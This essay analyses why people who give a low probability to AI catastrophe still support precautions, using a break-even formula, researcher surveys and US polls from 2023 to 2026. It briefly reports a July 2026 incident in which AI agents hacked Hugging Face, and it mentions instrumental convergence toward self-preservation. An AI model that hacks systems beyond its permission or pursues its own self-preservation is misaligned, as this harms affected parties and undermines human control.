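# Why low credence in AI catastrophe often coexists with support for strong precautions

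## The gap between stated risk and endorsed precautions

The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signed statement gives no probability of extinction.

The extinction statement's signatories came from most parts of the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

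Some signatories thought extinction very unlikely. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, two days later, that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Scott Aaronson, who also signed, had put the chance at about 2 per cent that March in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. Many other people give a low probability but support serious measures, even though someone who thinks a disaster will almost certainly not happen seems to have little reason to want governments to restructure an industry to prevent it. Whether these positions are inconsistent depends on what the probability refers to, how burdensome the measure is and why the person supports it.

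### Credences, catastrophes and precautions

A credence is how likely a person thinks something is, expressed as a percentage. *p(doom)* is the informal name for a person's credence that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, but people use the term loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, gives several examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is also for extinction, but has no deadline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Because the three estimates differ in the outcome or period they cover, their average would not be meaningful.

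Aaronson noticed the same trouble with his own estimate of 2 per cent, which covered only the chance that the race to build generative AI would have a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a much higher figure for an existential catastrophe of any kind in the coming century, including one from nuclear war or ecological collapse. He expected AI to play some part in any such event because by then it would play some part in everything.

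"Catastrophe" covers outcomes on the scale of mass death, permanent human disempowerment or extinction. Surveys and speakers draw the line in different places, so a figure means little without its definition. A precaution is any measure meant to lower the risk. Precautions differ enormously in price, and a rough order from cheap to dear looks like this:

1. Safety research. Somebody pays for salaries and computing, and development carries on as before.
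2. Disclosure. Companies publish their test results and accidents, at some cost in staff time and secrecy.
3. Mandatory testing. A company cannot release a model until it passes, so a failed test costs months of sales.
4. Slowing. Everyone waits longer for whatever good AI would do, and developers who ignore the limit gain ground.
5. Halting. The world gives up further benefits for as long as the halt lasts, and governments have to police it.

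(A research programme on a wartime scale could cost more than a week's delay, so the order holds only for typical versions of each.)

Signing the Statement on AI Risk is compatible with every item on that list. The statement deliberately leaves out specific interventions. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, did not want to push a menu of 30 interventions because a long list "dilutes the message". The signatories also did not necessarily agree on the threat or the remedy. Other open letters have asked for more, and some of the statement's signatories did not sign them. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an AI safety FAQ, compares these letters. The pause letter of March 2023 called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign it. The Superintelligence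 Statement of 2025 also asked for restrictions on development, and no AI company leader had signed it by October of that year. Hinton and Bengio signed both it and the Statement on AI Risk.

### The break-even rule

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let p be the credence that the catastrophe happens if nobody takes the precaution, L the size of the loss, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C what the precaution costs. It is worth taking when

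r × p × L > C

and the credence at which the two sides are equal, the break-even probability, is

p* = C / (r × L).

The formula is standard in risk analysis. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, applied it to the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending against terrorism, generously assuming that the money removed 45 per cent of the risk. If a typical attack did $100 million of damage, the spending would pay for itself only if 1,667 attacks a year would otherwise succeed. If an attack did $200 billion of damage, the scale of 11 September 2001, about one a year would be enough. For a nuclear explosion in a crowded city, at $5 trillion, the threshold would be one in 30 years, an annual probability of a little over 3 per cent. The probability needed to justify the same spending therefore falls as the loss grows.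 Mueller and Stewart concluded that most of the money was wasted because the likely attacks were small, which shows that the formula has no built-in bias towards caution.

House fire insurance is another example. According to Stacker's *Most expensive types homeowner loss claims*, about one insured American home in 350 (0.28 per cent) had a fire or lightning claim each year between 2014 and 2018, and the average claim was $79,785. The average premium was $1,398 in 2021, according to Quicken Loans' *Homeowners insurance statistics*, but that also covers other perils, so this example uses an invented price of $300 a year for fire cover alone. If the policy covers the whole loss, r is 1 and p* is 300 / 79,785, or 0.38 per cent. The actual risk is lower, so in dollar terms the average buyer loses money.

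But L is how bad the loss is for the household, and a family that could not afford to rebuild loses more than the repair bill. If they count the fire as twice as bad as its dollar value, p* drops to 0.19 per cent and the policy is worth buying. About 88 per cent of American homeowners have insurance. Mortgage lenders often require it, so not all of these homeowners chose it freely, but people don't usually conclude that the others expect a fire.

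The same arithmetic works for AI, but the inputs are much less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 units. A research programme that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a credence of 0.1 per cent. A halt that costs 1,000 units and removes nine tenths of the risk breaks even at about 11 per cent. A person with a credence of 2 per cent should back the research and oppose the halt. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might put the loss a hundred times higher, in which case even the halt breaks even at about 0.1 per cent.

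This is why a low p alone doesn't show inconsistency. In discussing states' legal duties, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the argument of some critics of AI regulation that one must discount the threat by the unlikelihood that it will materialise. They are right, and multiplying by p does this. But the discounted threat is still greater than zero, and a critic would also need to know someone's r, L and C to show that their position is incoherent.

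People who agree on p can disagree about the other three. In the Alignment Forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction*, one commenter argued that a 10 per cent risk would probably justify a delay of a few years. Another replied that a person who joined a coalition for delay could not control how long the delay lasted. They were disagreeing about C, and Aaronson's position also depends on C. He gave the AI race a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central role in *saving* humanity. A halt would give up that chance, so for him C is on the same scale as the loss a halt would prevent, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

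The comparison with insurance has limits. Insurers know p from decades of fire records, but nobody has such records for AI, and nobody knows r for an AI law with much confidence. A policy also pays out after the fire, whereas a precaution against extinction is worthless unless it works beforehand. And if L is large enough, p* becomes so small that almost any measure seems to pass. Against this sort of reasoning, Mueller and Stewart quote Schneier's criticism of people who imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain, which he made about twelve years before he signed the Statement on AI Risk. But a huge L does not justify a measure that removes no risk, and it counts just as much against a measure that might make things worse.

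### Four explanations

A charitable explanation is that people choose coherently, and their credence in catastrophe is above the break-even probability for the measure they support. Few people calculate this explicitly, but if this explanation is right, they should act roughly as if they had. Their support should fall when the measure becomes more burdensome or when they learn that it would remove only a small part of the risk, and people with higher credences should accept more burdensome measures.

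Flat support across a wide range of credences would be a warning sign, because it could reflect what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect, in which strong feeling leads people to focus on a bad outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. Mueller and Stewart blame probability neglect for much counterterrorism spending. But flat support doesn't prove neglect. If p* for safety research is 0.1 per cent, people with credences of 1 per cent and 50 per cent should both support it. Only questions about expensive measures can distinguish neglect from a low threshold.

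Framing is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. It can distort the credence, the support or both. Schneier is an example of framing affecting support. He read the statement as a comparison, thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, and called that "a really low bar". After seeing the headlines about extinction, he wrote that he should have paid attention to that word instead. To detect framing, a researcher gives randomly chosen halves of a sample different wordings of the same question. If the gap shrinks or vanishes under one of them, wording accounts for some or all of the gap.

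In a decision hedge, one of two largely unrelated kinds of hedging, a person backs a precaution as insurance against their own estimate being wrong. Suppose someone's best guess is 1 per cent, but they think there is a one in ten chance that the true figure is 20 per cent. Averaging over that doubt gives 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the best guess they would give a pollster. Backing the precaution is coherent, but the best guess alone leaves out the doubt that motivates it. Asking for a range as well as a point estimate would reveal that doubt.

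A reputational hedge protects the person's standing whatever happens. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected a similar motive among company leaders. He thought the letter's lack of detail was a big draw for them because it advertised the power of their technology without any concrete action that might limit their options. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, added that the regulation these leaders were asking for would cement their power.

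AI company leaders signed the open letter that proposed no restrictions and mostly did not sign the others, which fits that suspicion. It fits coherent choice equally well, since a pause requires more sacrifice than a statement, especially from AI companies. Altman objected that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Better evidence would come from what leaders do when a measure is about to become binding, such as lobbying against a bill after praising its aims, or from private statements that differ from their public ones.

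Support may also rest on other harms. A voter who wants mandatory testing because of fraud or lost jobs will support it even if they think the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero. Schneier agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that more urgent harms deserved more weight, but he still signed the statement on extinction risk. Axios reported that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered mainstream conversation. To measure how much support rests on such concerns, a survey could ask people whether they would still favour a measure if AI could not cause a catastrophe.

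Several of these can be true of one person, as with Schneier, and a mixture is probably normal in a large sample.

### Whether anyone holds both views

Headline figures often cannot show whether the same people assign a low probability to AI catastrophe and support strong precautions, which is worth checking before explaining the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two well-known figures from 2023: AI researchers in a survey gave a median probability of 5 per cent to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 70 per cent of American voters in a poll agreed with the wording of the Statement on AI Risk. Together these look like low credence alongside high support, but the first figure comes from researchers and the second from voters, so these two numbers alone don't show that any one person holds both views.

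If half the respondents in one sample give a low credence to AI catastrophe and 70 per cent back a measure, at least 20 per cent must hold both views, because the 30 per cent who do not back it can make up at most 30 points of the low-credence 50. In general, the minimum overlap is the sum of the two shares minus 100 per cent, or zero if the sum is below 100. The maximum is the smaller share, here 50 per cent. Any overlap from 20 to 50 per cent would produce the same two headline figures, and only a table that matches each person's two answers can narrow the range.

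Kestin and Soares asked 89 people both questions before a Harvard event in March 2026 at which Soares presented the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of these respondents, 43 per cent put the risk below 40 per cent, and 93 per cent agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Between 36 and 43 per cent of respondents therefore held both views.

The arithmetic is sound, but the respondents were an unusual group who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and "below 40 per cent" includes credences that most people would find frightening. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Their credences were therefore conditional on nobody taking strong precautions, and a respondent who expected governments to step in could have had a much lower credence overall.

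## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The researchers' median of 5 per cent, one of the two figures that Kestin and Soares cited, comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. This figure is probably the best-known expert estimate of the risk. The respondents also answered questions about safety research and the speed of AI progress, so we can compare the same group's credences and views on precautions.

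Katja Grace, who leads the forecasting project AI Impacts, ran the survey with colleagues and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). They looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

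The survey was done in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and expectations were changing fast. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The answers therefore show what researchers thought three years ago. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later wave, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but the public argument has mostly been about the 2023 figures.

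Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What the respondent gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

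The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent.

The second row drew higher answers than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely outcome. The difference could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, but the 2022 survey had the same medians, so the wording probably affected the answers.

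In a fourth question, the survey asked everyone to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will exist, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and the mean was 9 per cent. About two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad one.

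### Safety research and speed

Seventy per cent of respondents thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does. Respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, about 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower".

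The minimum-overlap calculation shows that many respondents combined a low credence with support for safety research. About 62 per cent gave less than 10 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, so at least 32 per cent must have done that and also wanted more safety research. With a stricter cut-off of 5 per cent, the minimum is 12 per cent. (Most questions went to random subsets of the sample, so these are estimates for the whole group.)

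For slower progress, the minimum is zero and the maximum is 35 per cent. The headline figures also show that at least 35 per cent wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. At least 17 per cent gave a probability of 10 per cent or more on the extinction wording that drew the most high answers, but still did not want slower progress. This is the reverse of the usual puzzle, and it is just as easy to explain if they expected great benefits from AI.

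These answers are roughly coherent. Under the invented figures for the break-even rule, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would want more research but not a halt. The question about speed also made slowing easier to support, because respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so nobody would lose ground to rivals. Even so, only about a third preferred slower progress.

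The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it looks. The question defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, as well as work on long-term existential risks, and it mentioned no trade-offs. A respondent who thought extinction impossible could easily say yes, and many respondents had other reasons to. Elsewhere in the survey, 86 per cent said AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent said the same of worsening inequality.

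Grace and colleagues also described the technical problem of getting an advanced AI to do what people want rather than just what they literally ask for. Just over half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Some of the support for safety research must therefore come from concern about other harms, though the published figures do not show how much.

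Opinion on speed may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is well above the 35 per cent of 2023, but the questions differ. "Frontier" development covers only the most advanced systems, so limiting it would sacrifice less than slowing AI as a whole, and "slowing or stopping" counts support for a mild measure together with support for a drastic one.

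Specialists who agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do about it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 of 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers suggested different remedies, and some explained why a particular remedy might be worse than the problem. In terms of the break-even rule, they disagreed about r and C.

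### The dispute over the survey

The 5 per cent figure made headlines in January 2024, and several researchers invited to take part in the survey objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their criticisms. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that it was vague about what the AI could do and when.

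The lack of a mechanism is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on the number, because nobody can estimate how much of the risk a given precaution would remove. It matters less if the aim is only to find out whether AI researchers dismiss the possibility. Grace defended the question on those grounds and thought at least one survey should include it.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them assumed there was cause for alarm, partly because some asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day outperform people at everything. The question about five outcomes included that assumption, but the three extinction questions did not. If the assumption inflated the answers, the five-outcome question should have produced the highest mean, but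 it produced the lowest, 9 per cent against 14 to 19. The comparison is imperfect because dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes is a different task from giving a single probability, but it counts against this part of the criticism.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. This complaint is harder to answer, since nobody asked them to justify their figures. Grace and colleagues concede much of it, writing that AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, and that small changes in wording changed the answers a lot, which is a reason to distrust the numbers.

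Critics also questioned the survey's sample and funding. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that people who reply to such invitations have less email or a strong wish to be heard. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

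Grace replied in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey because of that subject.

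That deals with worried people who were keen to take part, but not with sceptics who stayed away, as Dietterich did. From a tiny informal poll, Grace guessed that opinions of some kind might account for a tenth of the refusals. Suppose that of every 100 people invited, 15 answer and 85 do not, and that a tenth of the 85 stay away because they think the risk is zero. If everyone else resembles the respondents, the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where AI Impacts reports that the answer is still 5 per cent. A boycott of that size would therefore not have changed the median, but a much larger one would have, and that is hard to rule out when 85 per cent did not answer.

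Grace also considers whether people unused to probabilities write "5 per cent" when they mean something tiny, a worry prompted by experiments with other answer scales. She doubts it, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1. But she accepts that it is unclear which outcome respondents were judging. The questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents' comments suggest that they had something other than literal extinction in mind. "AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" is therefore a loose summary of their answers.

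### Overstated, but worth worrying about

Field (2025) conducted a smaller survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He questioned 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those he emailed. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements.

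The average answers show the same combination. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, respondents in industry averaged 3.6 for "overstated" and 3.7 for "should be concerned". Academics averaged 3.3 and 4.0. Only the safety researchers clearly disagreed with "overstated" and agreed with "should be concerned", averaging 1.6 and 4.7.

The two statements are compatible. People who call the risk "overstated" are comparing it with what others say about it. Someone who keeps hearing 50 per cent but believes 2 per cent can think the claims are exaggerated and still want specialists to work on the problem. Concern among researchers is also one of the least demanding precautions to support. When Field asked when humanity should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, there was little consensus. Most safety researchers wanted it "eventually, but not soon",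 and people in industry were more divided.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

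Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. The texts barely changed respondents' opinions. A few pages may be too little to overcome unfamiliarity, but the result doesn't support his explanation. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

### What worries researchers most

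A team at University College London (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) argues against asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. In June and July 2024 the team asked researchers an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

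They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into categories. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people. That figure excludes the 4 per cent who worried about aligning AI with human values or keeping control of it, and the 1 per cent who worried about human disempowerment, which Grace and colleagues had counted together with extinction.

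The response rate was lower than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited, after dropping a fifth of the completed surveys because the consent box was not ticked. AI Impacts cites both figures in arguing that its own method was better.

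Even if both surveys were perfectly representative, 3 per cent and 5 per cent would not conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A homeowner asked for their greatest worry about the house might mention damp in the cellar, but still insure against a fire they think very unlikely.

A researcher's top worry depends on how likely, how bad and how close each problem seems compared with the others. If misinformation got much worse next year, some researchers who now name extinction would name misinformation instead, although their credence in extinction had not changed. A researcher's view of a policy also depends on what the policy costs and whether it would work. A cheaper way to test models could change that view without changing the researcher's credence in extinction or ranking of worries.

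So the London survey cannot show that researchers think extinction unlikely. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, answers the title question of her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey suggests only that few researchers put the existential threat first. Karanam adds that the 3 per cent figure doesn't tell the full story, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

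The same survey is better evidence that people support rules for AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Yet two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts, and more than 65 per cent wanted some limit on the text and images companies may use for training.

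About half the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent). But O'Donovan and colleagues found that they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which goes against the idea that more worry leads to more caution. Believing that AI will become very powerful can make a person more afraid of it or more eager for it, so the worried respondents and the eager ones may be different people.

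### People who work on the risk

People who work on these dangers give much higher credences. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same as the median for AI researchers on two of the three extinction questions in 2023.

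The figures are not fully comparable. The summit's question did not mention AI, so some of the 25 per cent may reflect the risk of nuclear war or engineered diseases. Selection bias is also a much bigger problem for the summit's figure than for the 2023 survey, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career on reducing it.

Their priorities differed from other researchers' in kind as well as strength. Of the 59, 43 wanted their community to put more effort into the danger that a group of people uses AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards less effort on the danger that AI itself takes over, mainly because of those who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy were near the top. Technical safety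 research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15 per cent.

This is compatible with 70 per cent of AI researchers wanting safety research to have a higher priority, because the two groups had different comparison points. The researchers were judging what society as a whole does, while the safety leaders were judging where their own community should put its next person or dollar. Someone can think a danger is the greatest of all and still think it already gets its share of that community's effort.

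The organisers did not list a slowdown or pause as a separate category, though one respondent wrote that it deserved "much more". A credence of 25 per cent would justify a halt in the invented example, but the organisers did not ask whether respondents with that credence would support one.

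## American opinion polls from 2023 to autumn 2026

Whether governments adopt strong precautions depends more on voters than on AI researchers. American pollsters have asked the public about the danger and the precautions since early 2023. That spring, most people called extinction from AI unlikely and worried little about AI, but wanted it regulated. By autumn 2026, almost three quarters said they were concerned about human survival, and support for regulation was still high.

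### Two surveys in spring 2023

Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, ran two surveys seven weeks apart. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the first. On 14 April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, 2,444 adults answered it through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so few people can have joined because they cared about AI. Elsey and Moss adjusted the results for age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, so their percentages are estimates for all American adults.

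An estimated 51 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and 25 per cent opposed it. Seventy per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Yet only 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 per cent within 10 years. In daily life, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI.

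Many people must have had a low credence in catastrophe and still supported precautions. If 78 per cent of adults did not call extinction within 50 years even moderately likely, and 51 per cent supported a pause, at least 29 per cent did both. The minimum is 48 per cent for an FDA-style regulator. The public is a clearer case of the puzzle than AI researchers are, because the minimum overlap between low credence and support for slower progress was zero among the researchers.

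Rethink Priorities ran the second survey on 2 and 3 June, days after the Statement on AI Risk appeared. An estimated 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. This time the 2,407 respondents gave a percentage for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26 per cent, the median 15 per cent and the most common answer about 1 per cent. About 13 per cent gave exactly zero. A headline could accurately report the mean, the median or the most common answer, but each would give readers a very different idea of what Americans believe.

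Even the public's median is three times the researchers' 5 per cent, and it is above the 11 per cent at which a halt broke even in the invented example. Under that example's assumptions, more than half the public would have been right to want a halt.

I would be wrong to lean on that, though, if 15 per cent was not a considered estimate, and it probably wasn't.

In April, ten times as many people had chosen nuclear war as had chosen AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Someone who ranks them that way and gives AI a 15 per cent chance must put the combined chance of extinction from the two above 30 per cent, which is surprising for a person who worries "only a little". Rethink Priorities cautioned that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that their answers could depend heavily on how the question was asked.

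### A pause in two wordings

Elsey and Moss modelled their pause question on one from the polling firm YouGov, which had found 58 to 61 per cent support across three versions. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter. Elsey and Moss wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They suggest that this more neutral wording may explain why they found less support, at 51 per cent.

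It may, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition, and 60 per cent still supported the pause. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two pollsters, so differences between the samples could also explain the gap.

Two other polls show how large such differences can be. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked about an FDA-style regulator for AI, and 55 per cent were in favour and 41 per cent against. Three months later Elsey and Moss used very similar wording and found 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent against. This 15-point gap is larger than the one on the pause, where the wording was deliberately different. News about AI between the two polls may have changed some people's minds, but a difference of under ten points between two firms' polls is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

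### Who wanted a pause, and who disagreed

Elsey and Moss also found that people were more likely to support a pause if they gave a higher probability to extinction within 50 years, worried more about AI or expected it to do more harm than good. Those who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. These associations held after controlling for people's other attitudes and for characteristics such as age, sex and party.

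People who expected AI to do more good than harm were again more likely to oppose an FDA-style regulator, but worry and belief in extinction were not robustly linked to views on the regulator. This fits the break-even rule, since a regulator is less burdensome than a pause, but it fits equally well with people wanting a regulator because of other harms. The question about good and harm can't distinguish these explanations, because anyone who expects extinction presumably also expects more harm than good.

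The oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, but belief that extinction was at all likely declined with age. Women were more supportive of a pause than men and more sceptical that AI would become more intelligent than people. Among otherwise similar people, those who thought extinction was at all likely were more supportive of a pause, but something else must have raised support among older people and women.

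For *Rethink Priorities' Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation put the Statement on AI Risk to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. About 31 per cent disagreed with it. Researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and some people mentioned more than one:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
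| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

Many respondents objected to the comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They thought it set a high standard, whereas Schneier had thought it set a low one. Others had heard such warnings before, including one who recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity.

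Disagreeing with the statement did not always mean opposing precautions. One respondent who rejected the extinction risk still thought AI "should be carefully used and monitored". Another was more afraid of governments using AI on their own people, though this does not show whether that respondent supported precautions.

### Four polls in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Four national polls appeared within about a month.

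Four polls asked Americans about the dangers of AI, but their questions measured different things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the most alarming headline figure, with 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the firm Public First for Politico. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

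| Poll | Subject of the question | Measure | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Concern | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| CBS News | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worry | Most worried |
| Politico | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Likelihood, in words | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant" risk, 26% moderate |
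| AP-NORC | The government should ensure that AI stays under human control | Importance | About 80% extremely or very important |

Elsey and Moss criticised a similar question in 2023, when YouGov found 46 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. They pointed out that a "concerned" person might think extinction probable, think it would be terrible if it happened, or simply feel anxious. Quinnipiac's wording has the same ambiguity, and "could potentially" makes it even easier to express concern. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and has young children can truthfully answer "very concerned". In the break-even rule's terms, concern is closer to p × L than to p.

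The Politico question comes closer to measuring credence. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. The 63 per cent who called it at least moderate could still include many people with low credences, since one person's "moderate" risk may be 5 per cent and another's 40.

Answers to policy questions depended on the options offered. Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing, for the sake of significant benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose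 to pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Some of the 48 per cent would probably have chosen to slow down if that had been an option.

Many people who worry about AI do not want the most drastic measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, at least 43 per cent of respondents were concerned about human survival but did not choose the option to stop. In the Politico poll, at least 15 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not choose a pause.

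### Support for rules before the alarm

Support for regulating AI was high before fear of extinction spread, which suggests that this fear did not create the demand for rules. Elsey and Moss cite a poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE in which 82 per cent of adults supported government regulation of AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

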